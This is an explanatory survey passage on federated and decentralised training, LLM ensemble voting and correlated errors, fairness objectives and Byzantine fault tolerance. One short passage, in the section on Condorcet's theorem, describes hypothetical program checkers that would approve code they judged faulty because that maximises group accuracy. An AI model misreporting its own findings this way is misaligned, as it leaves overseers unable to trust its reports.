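Li, Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the losses, the gap between the shared model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of training steps each client takes. They believed this was the first convergence theorem for federated averaging to allow both for data that differs between clients and for clients that miss some rounds.

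The guarantee depends on several conditions. Each client's loss must be smooth (its slope changes gradually) and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The slopes computed from random batches must be limited in size and noise. The learning rate must also fall during training. Li, Yang and colleagues show that if it stays fixed, the model can stop short of the optimum by a distance proportional to the learning rate and to the number of local steps beyond the first. In the example of A and B with five local steps, cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.005 moves the settling value from 0.81 to 0.90, but the model then takes 35 rounds instead of 6 to get 99% of the way to that value.

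The bound is looser when clients differ more. Li, Yang and colleagues measure the difference as

Γ = F* − Σₖ pₖFₖ*

where F* is the lowest loss that one shared model can achieve, Fₖ* is the lowest that client k could achieve alone, and pₖ is the client's weight. For A and B, who could each reach zero alone, Γ is about 0.23. The bound also contains a term that grows with the square of the number of local steps. Too few local steps waste messages and too many cause drift, so some number in between needs the fewest rounds.

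Karimireddy and colleagues studied how bad drift can be by constructing bowl-shaped losses for which federated averaging's error after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G measures how far the clients' slopes differ. Doubling the number of rounds cuts this minimum error only to a quarter. Taking one step per round on the same losses removes a fixed fraction of the error each time, so this simpler method eventually reduces the error much faster than federated averaging, which was meant to speed it up.

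Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so theorems of this kind generally guarantee only that training reaches a point where the joint loss is nearly flat. The model at that point may not be good. The evidence that federated averaging works on neural networks in practice is mainly experimental.

As of July 2026, theory only partly explained when and why local steps help with realistic differences in data, even for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped but may have a flat bottom. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap and compares federated averaging with a method in which clients use the same amount of computation to measure the slope at one point more precisely. One part of that method's error shrinks only with the number of rounds, however much the clients compute. In federated averaging, the corresponding part shrinks with the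 number of rounds multiplied by the number of local steps per round, but differences in curvature and disagreement between the clients' slopes at the joint optimum add further errors. Local steps are worthwhile when these added errors are small. Earlier results often required the slopes to be similar everywhere, which would not be true of many real groups of clients.

### Two corrections for drift

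The best-known early corrections either hold clients back or adjust the direction of their steps. FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, holds them back. Client k minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

where w_t is the shared model it received and μ sets the strength of the pull towards it. With A and B each minimising this new loss fully, the shared model settles at 10(1 + μ)/(20 + 11μ). This is 0.5 without the pull, 0.65 with μ = 1 and 0.85 with μ = 10. A stronger pull reduces the error but slows training, with 99% of the way taking 4 rounds at μ = 1 and 14 at μ = 10.

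FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices. Dropping these devices can bias the model if, for example, people with older phones write differently. In its developers' tests on highly varied data, FedProx was on average 22 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging. But Karimireddy and colleagues found no theoretical advantage when they compared the two methods under matching assumptions.

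Their own method, SCAFFOLD, changes the direction of each step. Client k keeps an estimate cₖ of the slope of its own loss, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. The client then steps by

w ← w − s(gₖ − cₖ + c)

The correction subtracts the client's estimated slope, cₖ, from its current slope, gₖ, and adds the average estimate across all clients, c. At the joint optimum of 10/11, A's slope is +0.91 and B's is −0.91, so under federated averaging A would step towards 0 and B towards 1. With accurate estimates, cₖ equals gₖ for each client and c is zero, so both corrected steps are zero and the model stays at the optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) identifies the slopes at the joint optimum as the ideal basis for the correction, but clients have to learn them during training because nobody knows the optimum beforehand.

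Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges no matter how much the clients' data differ. But each client must store cₖ between rounds and send its change in cₖ along with its model update, which roughly doubles the traffic. A dozen hospitals can do this easily, but it is harder for millions of phones because a phone that takes part only occasionally will hold an outdated cₖ.

### Averaging without a server

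Clients can also compute an average without a server. In gossip averaging, a client picks a neighbour, and both replace their values with the mean of the two. Suppose four clients in a ring hold the values 8, 0, 0 and 0. The first two average their values, giving 4, 4, 0, 0. The middle two then do the same, giving 4, 2, 2, 0. Finally, the first and last clients, which are neighbours on the ring, average theirs, leaving every client with 2, the average of the original values.

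This works because a completed exchange doesn't change the total, so the members can only agree on the original average. When robots in a swarm copy each other's opinions, by contrast, chance and the quality of the options decide which existing opinion survives. Gossip also requires both members to complete each exchange. If the first member had moved from 8 to 4 but its neighbour had missed the message and stayed at 0, the total would have dropped to 4 and the group would have agreed on 1.

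Members can also weight the average by the number of examples each one holds. Each member gossips two quantities, nₖ·wₖ and nₖ, and divides the first average by the second. For the clients with 100, 100 and 800 examples, the averages are −200 and about 333, which again gives −0.6.

Gossip learning alternates local training with such exchanges. Seddik and colleagues describe it as federated learning extended to a fully decentralised network. It removes the single point of failure but spreads information more slowly. On a ring, the number of exchanges each member needs to reach near-agreement grows roughly with the square of the number of members. Members also keep training between exchanges, so their models usually differ a little, and the group has only approximately one joint model unless it finishes with enough exchanges and no further training.

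### Swarm learning in medicine

"Swarm learning" is federated learning over a network of peers. Despite its name, it merges models rather than having a swarm choose an option, so no peer advertises a favourite, recruits supporters or waits for a quorum. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) presented the method in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, published in Nature. Hospitals often have too few patients to train a reliable diagnostic model, and privacy law limits what they can share. The team objected that ordinary federated learning still leaves the model's parameters with a central custodian, which concentrates power.

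In one design, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and shares only the model's parameters. A permissioned blockchain, a tamper-resistant record that only approved members can join, manages the network. One member still has to merge the parameters. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* explains that the members elect one of themselves to act as the server and that this role changes hands during training.

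Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis, leukaemia and lung diseases. They used more than 16,400 blood transcriptomes, which record how active a person's genes are, from 127 clinical studies, and more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The merged classifiers outperformed those trained at individual sites. According to *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications*, the team simulated the network by dividing data sets among several nodes. The results therefore show that the method can learn from divided medical data, but they are weaker evidence of how it would run between real hospitals.

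*Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* (2025) describes a model trained on breast scans held at three institutions, in Switzerland, Britain and Germany, and tested on patients from another German hospital. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random scan with cancer above a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The swarm-trained model scored 0.807, while the models trained at single sites scored 0.743, 0.703 and 0.538.

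Beating a model trained at a single site is a fairly easy test, since more data usually help however they are combined. A harder test is to compare the merged model with one trained on all the data in one place. *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis* made this comparison for bone fractures. On 800 patients from outside the original study, the swarm-trained model scored 0.953 on the same measure and the centrally trained one 0.961, a difference that was not statistically significant. The centrally trained model also scored higher, 0.896 to 0.846, on a measure of how precisely the models located and labelled what they found.

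Hospitals considering such a network also need to know whether admitting another member would help. In October 2026, Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues reported in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* that no study had yet quantified the effect of admitting an outside centre.

### Tuning language models with small adapters

Sending a large language model back and forth takes a lot of bandwidth, so clients adapting one to their own text can train small additions to it, called adapters, and leave the original parameters fixed. In the common low-rank design, a large table of parameters W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

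Merging adapters brings back the problem of averaging products. Suppose one client has B = 3 and A = 1, and another has B = 1 and A = 3. Each client's product adds 3 to W. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets 2 and 2, whose product is 4 instead of 3. The server can avoid this error by multiplying each pair before averaging, but this gives up some of the saving. It can also fix A for all clients and average only B, but this limits what the adapter can learn.

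### Pretraining across distant sites

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, normally takes place in one data centre where thousands of processors exchange results after every step. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the logic of federated averaging to spread this work across distant sites. Each site trains for many steps on its own, and the sites then merge their changes. If θ is the shared model and θᵣ the model at site r after local training, the merge is

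θ ← θ − α · (1/R) Σᵣ (θ − θᵣ)

where R is the number of sites and α a second learning rate. With α = 1 this is the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo's usual version adds momentum, which carries part of earlier changes into the next one.

Merging models less often can reduce their quality, but often not by much. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two sites, perplexity was 34.1 when merging after every step, 35.4 when merging every 128 steps, and 36.4 when merging every 512 steps. Going from 128 to 512 steps cut the traffic from 94 gigabytes to 24. The paper's own method, which compresses what the sites send, needed 6.7 gigabytes and reached 35.5. With four sites, merging every 128 steps did slightly better than merging after every step.

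*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind that the team knew of in March 2026. The run produced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had trained models of 10 and 40 billion parameters and admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone join who had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round.

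Each participant trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, before merging. To keep the messages small, it divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits. Participants stored whatever they had left out and added most of it to their next message, so small but persistent changes eventually got through. Merging took 70 seconds a round, so the processors were training about 94% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, each merge had taken 8.3 minutes for a much smaller model.

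Covenant-72B performed close to models of similar size trained in data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B had trained on almost twice as much text, but it dates from 2023 and was well behind the best models by 2026. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training across distant machines.

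Covenant-72B avoided much of the trouble caused by differences in participants' data, because they all downloaded assigned portions of a common collection of text. They contributed computing power rather than private knowledge. The merge was also less neutral than a fixed averaging rule, because a program called a validator chose whose updates to include. It tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each lowered the model's loss, and scored the participants. The selected updates were rescaled so that no unusually large one would dominate, then counted equally.

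Two papers from 2026 continue work on the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by teams at Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a successor. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* combines long local training with communication between neighbours, as in gossip averaging.

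## When a group is more accurate than its members

Groups of AI systems often outperform their members, as the hospitals' merged classifiers did, but combining opinions does not guarantee a gain. The classic argument for expecting one concerns a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It has four premises:

1. Each member is right more often than chance.
2. Members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.
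3. Members report what they believe.
4. The aggregation rule gives each member a sensible weight.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. If an odd number n of independent members are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k members are right.

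| Accuracy of each member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Almost 100% |

With two options, if members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the group less accurate. With more than two options, the group can still be accurate in that case if the members' wrong answers are spread out. If 40% of members tend to pick the right answer out of four and 20% pick each of the others, a large group will almost always choose correctly. But if 45% tend to pick the same wrong answer, the group will almost always choose that one.

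Members may have a reason to misreport their findings even when all are designed to make the group accurate. Suppose five checkers, each right 80% of the time, examine a program that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the group releases it only if all five approve. One checker judges the program faulty. Its vote matters only if the other four approve, and then the five findings together make the program 64 times as likely to be sound as faulty. A checker designed to maximise the group's accuracy would therefore approve despite its own finding, and if all five did this, the group would release every program.

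Equal votes make sense only if members are about equally accurate. A majority of three independent members with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% is right 79% of the time, so the best member would do better alone. The most accurate rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's accuracy. This gives a weight of 2.2 to the member at 90% and 0.4 to each of the others. Under this rule, it takes at least six members at 60% to outvote the one at 90%.

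The best rule also depends on which errors do the most harm. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more members of the public. If each classifier wrongly flags 10% of other speakers, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1% of them.

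### What shared errors do to a vote

Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. Let r be the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The share of members who are right varies from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

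p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For m independent members, the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the group:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 100 members are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at r = 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

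Effective size measures how much the vote varies, which does not fully determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* also proves a theorem about groups whose members err independently once their shared causes are taken into account. As such a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which those causes make each member more likely to be wrong than right.

For example, suppose the members of two groups are right 70% of the time on average. In the first group, members are right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the rest. In the second, they are right 75% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 25% on the tenth. The correlation is about 0.11 in both groups, so their effective sizes match. But as members are added, the first group approaches perfect accuracy, although correlation slows its improvement, while the second continues to get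 one question in ten wrong.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each member's answer depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all members. In their model, if members are right 70% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, the majority's error rate cannot fall below about 17%, however large the group.

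### How alike language models' errors are

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text with similar methods, so their errors may overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

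Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a group's weaker models with stronger ones may therefore make the members more accurate but reduce the benefit of combining them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models tend to err on the same questions, which is the correlation used in the formula for effective size. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators gave counted as correct. Over 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

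The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Picking the best model requires knowing some right answers beforehand, but so did one of the more elaborate voting rules Kohli tried, which weighted models by accuracy. The stable rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

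When all nine models gave the same answer, they were also wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Someone who checks only the split votes would miss these errors.

Some of what Kohli counts as error may be reasonable disagreement, since the human annotators were divided on many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. The study covers only classification and choosing the better of two responses, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models or open-ended work could give a different figure.

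It is less clear whether mixing models from different developers helps. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running small open models. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model agreed so closely before exchanging messages that, by the formula above, 30 copies were worth about one. Mixing models from three developers was the only change tested that raised the limit on a team's effective size. In Kohli's panel, however, models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.39, not much below the 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different developers. Kim and colleagues' result may explain the difference, since Kohli's models were generally stronger.

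Giving members different information can help even if they all run the same model. In the study of council meetings, three classifiers used one model but received their input in different forms. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. This is only one case, but it fits the theory that the benefit depends on members making different mistakes, regardless of who built them.

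### Averaging numerical estimates

When members estimate a number, the group can average their estimates instead of voting. If member i estimates xᵢ, the average is x̄ and the true value is t, then

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

When a group averages its members' estimates, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The group therefore cannot do worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than its best member. If the true value is 90 and two members estimate 85 and 115, their average of 100 is closer than 115 but further off than 85.

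Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested averaging with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose eight quantities that the models were unlikely to look up or recall, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. Three were business figures for unnamed companies, which the models had to estimate from earlier data. Each model answered every question 30 times, and a separate pool combined ten more answers per question from each model, for a total of 960. The table gives the error of each group's average as a percentage of the true value. The last column, calculated from Brenne and Meske's reported medians, gives the pool's error when its median is used instead of its average.

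| Quantity | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pool, average | Pool, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income worldwide | 14.3 | 20.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 14.6 |
| Cost of rebuilding the subway | 126.3 | 403.1 | 40.7 | 72.1 | 11.1 |
| Restaurant spending per person | 13.0 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 38.5 | 13.1 | 85.8 | 41.7 | 17.2 |
| Units of blood donated daily | 9.4 | 1.1 | 54.8 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
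| Share price, digital services | 15.0 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Share price, online retail | 15.9 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 15.0 | 20.1 |
| Streaming subscribers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Brenne and Meske emphasise that averaging reduced error in almost every case. Mathematically, averaging can't increase the error they measured, so only the size of the reduction is informative. GPT-5's individual answers about blood donation were off by 20% on average, but the average of those answers was off by only 9%, because some were too high and others too low. Averaging Claude's answers about the online retailer's share price didn't reduce the error, because all 30 were too low.

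Pooling the models gave the lowest error on only three questions, but it beat each individual model on five of the eight. Nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best on which question. The pool's median beat its average on five of the eight questions. On the subway question, a few enormous guesses distorted the average, and the median was much closer to the true answer.

The models were also overconfident. Each estimate came with a range that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. At least 90% of the ranges contained it in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and question. Estimates with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width could help a user decide which estimates to check. The study had eight questions, three models and no human crowd for comparison, which is too little to show how much pooling would help on other tasks.

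### Repeated averaging and influence

Members can also reach a joint estimate by repeatedly averaging their opinions with those of others. In the model that the American statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, member i replaces its opinion each round with

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j's opinion, and each member's weights add up to 1. If opinions can spread from every member to every other, directly or through others, and each member gives its own opinion some weight, the group converges on Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ, a weighted average of the starting opinions. The influence sᵢ is large if member i receives a lot of weight from others, especially from members who are themselves influential.

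Suppose one member is a hub. Each of the others gives half its weight to itself and half to the hub. The hub gives half its weight to itself and divides the rest equally among the others. If the hub starts at 10 and four others start at 0, all five hold 5 after one round and stay there, although the average of their starting values is 2. With a hundred others at 0, the result is still 5, because the hub keeps half the influence regardless of the group's size.

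The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson assumed that each starting opinion in such a group equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. They showed that as the group grows, its final opinion approaches the truth only if the largest individual influence shrinks towards zero. If all members' errors have the same variance, the group is as accurate as 1/Σᵢ sᵢ² independent members with equal influence, where sᵢ is member i's share of the influence. For a hub and 100 others, this is just under 4, so concentrated influence can lose as much information as correlated errors do.

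Gossip averaging avoids this problem because it gives every member an equal influence of 1/n. But if one client has eight times as much data as another and their data are alike, its estimate is more precise and should get more weight. Equal influence also doesn't help if all members share the same bias, because Golub and Jackson's result requires errors that cancel out.

### When a good average hides badly served clients

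The arguments so far assume that one answer is right for everyone. In federated learning, clients may need different models, so a merged model with a low average loss can still work badly for some of them.

In the earlier example, client A's loss was (w − 2)² and client B's was (w − 7)². Because A had more of the data, the weighted average loss was lowest at w = 2.5. At that point A's loss is 0.25 and B's is 20.25. The weighted average, 2.25, does not show that B's loss is 81 times A's.

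Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, saw no reason to assume that a model's eventual users would match the mix of examples it was trained on, which depends partly on which phones happen to take part. Their objective is to find the parameters that minimise the loss under the least favourable mix of clients:

minimise over w: max over λ of Σₖ λₖFₖ(w)

where the weights λₖ are at least zero and add up to 1. If any mix is possible, the least favourable one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. Training alternates between changing the model to lower the current weighted loss and shifting weight towards clients with high losses.

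Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a compromise called q-fair federated learning, which minimises

Σₖ pₖFₖ(w)^(q+1)/(q + 1)

where pₖ is the client's usual weight. The slope of each term is pₖFₖ(w)^q times the slope of Fₖ, so a client with a higher loss pulls harder on the model. Setting q = 0 gives the ordinary objective, and a very large q approaches the agnostic one. For clients A and B, the objectives give these results:

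| Objective | Value of w | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (q = 0) | 2.50 | 0.25 | 20.25 | 2.25 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 3.62 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| q-fair, q = 5 | 4.25 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Agnostic | 4.50 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

B's gains come at A's expense, and since A has most of the data, the average gets worse.

In three tests, the agnostic objective improved results for the worst-served group, but in two of them it worsened results elsewhere. Mohri and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, treating people with and without doctorates as two groups. The agnostic objective raised accuracy for the 413 people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5%, but overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. In a test with a language model, perplexity improved from 97 to 86 on documents but worsened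 from 63 to 78 on conversation. In a test with images of clothing, accuracy on the worst category rose from 71.2% to 74.5% with no loss of overall accuracy.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues got their most striking result on data from a network of vehicle sensors. Average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the worst-served tenth of clients and fell from 95.7% to 94.0% for the best-served tenth, while the overall average barely changed. On artificial data, accuracy for the worst-served tenth rose from 18.8% to 31.1%, but the overall average fell from 80.8% to 79.0%. Giving every client equal weight helped less on new data, possibly because the model fitted clients with few examples too closely.

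Fairness objectives also leave the operator to decide how much accuracy some clients should give up for others. The best values of q in these tests ranged from 0.001 to 5, so the operator has to try several. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the agnostic method's guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, which is a problem for phones because one may have only a few hundred. The remedy is to protect groups of clients instead of individuals, but then someone must define the groups, and a client whose needs differ from its group's can still go unnoticed.

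Both objectives also give more weight to clients with a high loss. A client may have a high loss because the model performs poorly on an unusual dialect, or because a faulty sensor has mislabelled the client's data. In the second case, the extra weight makes the shared model worse for the other clients without helping anyone.

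## Reaching agreement when some members are faulty or hostile

A plain average lets any member shift the result by any amount. If three robots measure temperatures of 10, 11 and 12 degrees and a broken fourth robot reports 50, the average is 20.75, well above anything the working robots measured. A hostile member can also report 50 to one robot and 0 to another, so that the two compute different averages.

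Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, through fault or malice. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The generals of a Byzantine army have surrounded a city and must decide whether to attack or retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

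### Agreement, validity and liveness

A successful decision meets three conditions. Agreement means all honest members end with the same result. Validity means the result is one the task allows. A common requirement is that if all honest members start with the same opinion, the group must adopt it. Liveness means the group reaches a result.

Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. If the generals always retreat, whatever they have seen, they agree and finish, but their plan doesn't depend on their opinions. If each general follows his own judgement, every plan has a loyal general's support, but the army may split. Generals who never decide can't disagree or choose a bad plan, but they also never finish.

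Lamport and colleagues simplify the problem by asking how one general, the commander, can send an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If every general sends his opinion this way, the loyal generals end up with identical lists of opinions. They can then all apply the same rule, such as majority vote, and get the same result.

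### Why three members cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. Since the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, he must also attack if the commander is the traitor.

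By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever the other lieutenant reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants act differently by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

More messages don't help, because the traitor can keep both stories consistent. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that three members, one of them faulty, cannot solve the problem in any number of rounds. Until then, engineers generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor. Relaxing the goal doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals, one of them a traitor, can't even guarantee that they will attack within ten minutes of one another.

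A third lieutenant makes the problem solvable. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of his own order and the two reported to him. If a traitorous commander sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to one, all three lieutenants count two attacks and one retreat, so all attack. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so he follows it.

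In general, a group of n members can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine members only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

A group needs four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. The three-member argument extends to larger groups. If 3f members could tolerate f traitors, three members could tolerate one by each simulating f members, because the traitor would control only f of the simulated members. The three-member argument rules this out. Pease and colleagues also proved that 3f + 1 members are enough, but their procedure takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and the number of messages grows quickly. In Lamport and colleagues' version, ten members guarding against three traitors may need 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages in the last round alone to distribute one member's opinion.

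### What the bound assumes

The bound applies when every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and members can detect that an expected message is missing. The last condition requires synchrony, meaning that message delays have a known limit and members' clocks roughly agree. Without such a limit, members can't tell a slow member from a dead one. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) cites an earlier proof that no algorithm can then guarantee that members both finish and agree exactly, even if only one of them is faulty. Some algorithms still reach exact agreement with probability 1, but with no fixed limit on how long they take. Language-model agents vary in response time, so an operator has to choose a deadline, and any honest agent that misses it counts as faulty.

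The bound also assumes that members can't sign their messages. If nobody can forge signatures, a lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing what they received. They then hold the same pair of orders and can apply the same fallback, such as retreating. Signed messages therefore let a group distribute an order despite any number of traitors. But if the group then takes a majority vote among its members' own opinions, honest members must still outnumber the f faulty ones, which takes at least 2f + 1 members.

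With or without signatures, someone has to know who the members are and choose f, the maximum number of faulty members to tolerate. An attacker who can pose as many different members could exceed any f.

### Trimming extreme values

If members are choosing a number, they can settle for numbers that are very close rather than identical, which takes far fewer messages. In Dolev and colleagues' method, each member sends its value to all the others, sorts the values it has, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. When f is more than 1, it averages only the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after it, which Dolev and colleagues prove is optimal for rules of this kind. The members then repeat the process with their new values.

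With f = 1, a member that has the values 10, 11, 12 and 50 drops 10 and 50 and averages the other two to get 11.5. Without trimming, the average would be 20.75. The method also works if the hostile member sends each honest member a different value.

| Honest member's value | Value the hostile member sends it | Values left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 11 and 12 | 11.5 |
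| 11 | 0 | 10 and 11 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 11 | 11 and 11 | 11 |

The honest members' values differed by at most 2 degrees before and now differ by at most 1. Dolev and colleagues prove that if n is at least 3f + 1, this spread shrinks by at least half in every round, so eight rounds bring the three honest members within 0.01 degrees of one another. A version of the method works without synchrony, but it requires more than 5f members.

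The result also stays within the range of the honest members' original values, which is what validity means here. A value above that range could survive trimming only if the f values dropped from the top were also above it. That would take f + 1 false values, but at most f members are hostile.

Trimming discarded an honest 10 along with the false 50, because it does not identify which member is hostile. A hostile member can also influence the result without reporting an extreme value. If it had reported 12 instead of 50, the average after trimming would still have been 11.5, whereas the three honest values average 11. And if the 50 came from a working robot that was the only one near a fire, trimming would remove the only report of the fire. Some methods of federated learning trim the parameters of clients' updates in a similar way.

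### Networks with missing links

Robots in a swarm can usually reach only their neighbours, so hostile members may be able to block or alter messages between distant parts of the group. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that exact agreement is possible if and only if faulty members make up less than a third of the group and number less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the remaining network. For two-way links, Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, state this requirement as a connectivity greater than 2f, where f is the number of faulty members.

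If the connectivity is at least 2f + 1, any two members have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them. Hostile members can sit on at most f of these routes, so most copies of a message arrive unaltered. A ring has a connectivity of only 2, because removing two members can split it. It therefore cannot tolerate one hostile member, however many honest members it has.

Methods that relay messages along separate routes usually require members to know the network's layout, which is impractical when the network is large or keeps changing. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) presents a form of trimming that uses only local information. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) identifies which networks allow this kind of method. In its version, a member always keeps its own value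 and trims only those it receives. To tolerate f faulty members, each member must hear from at least 2f + 1 others.

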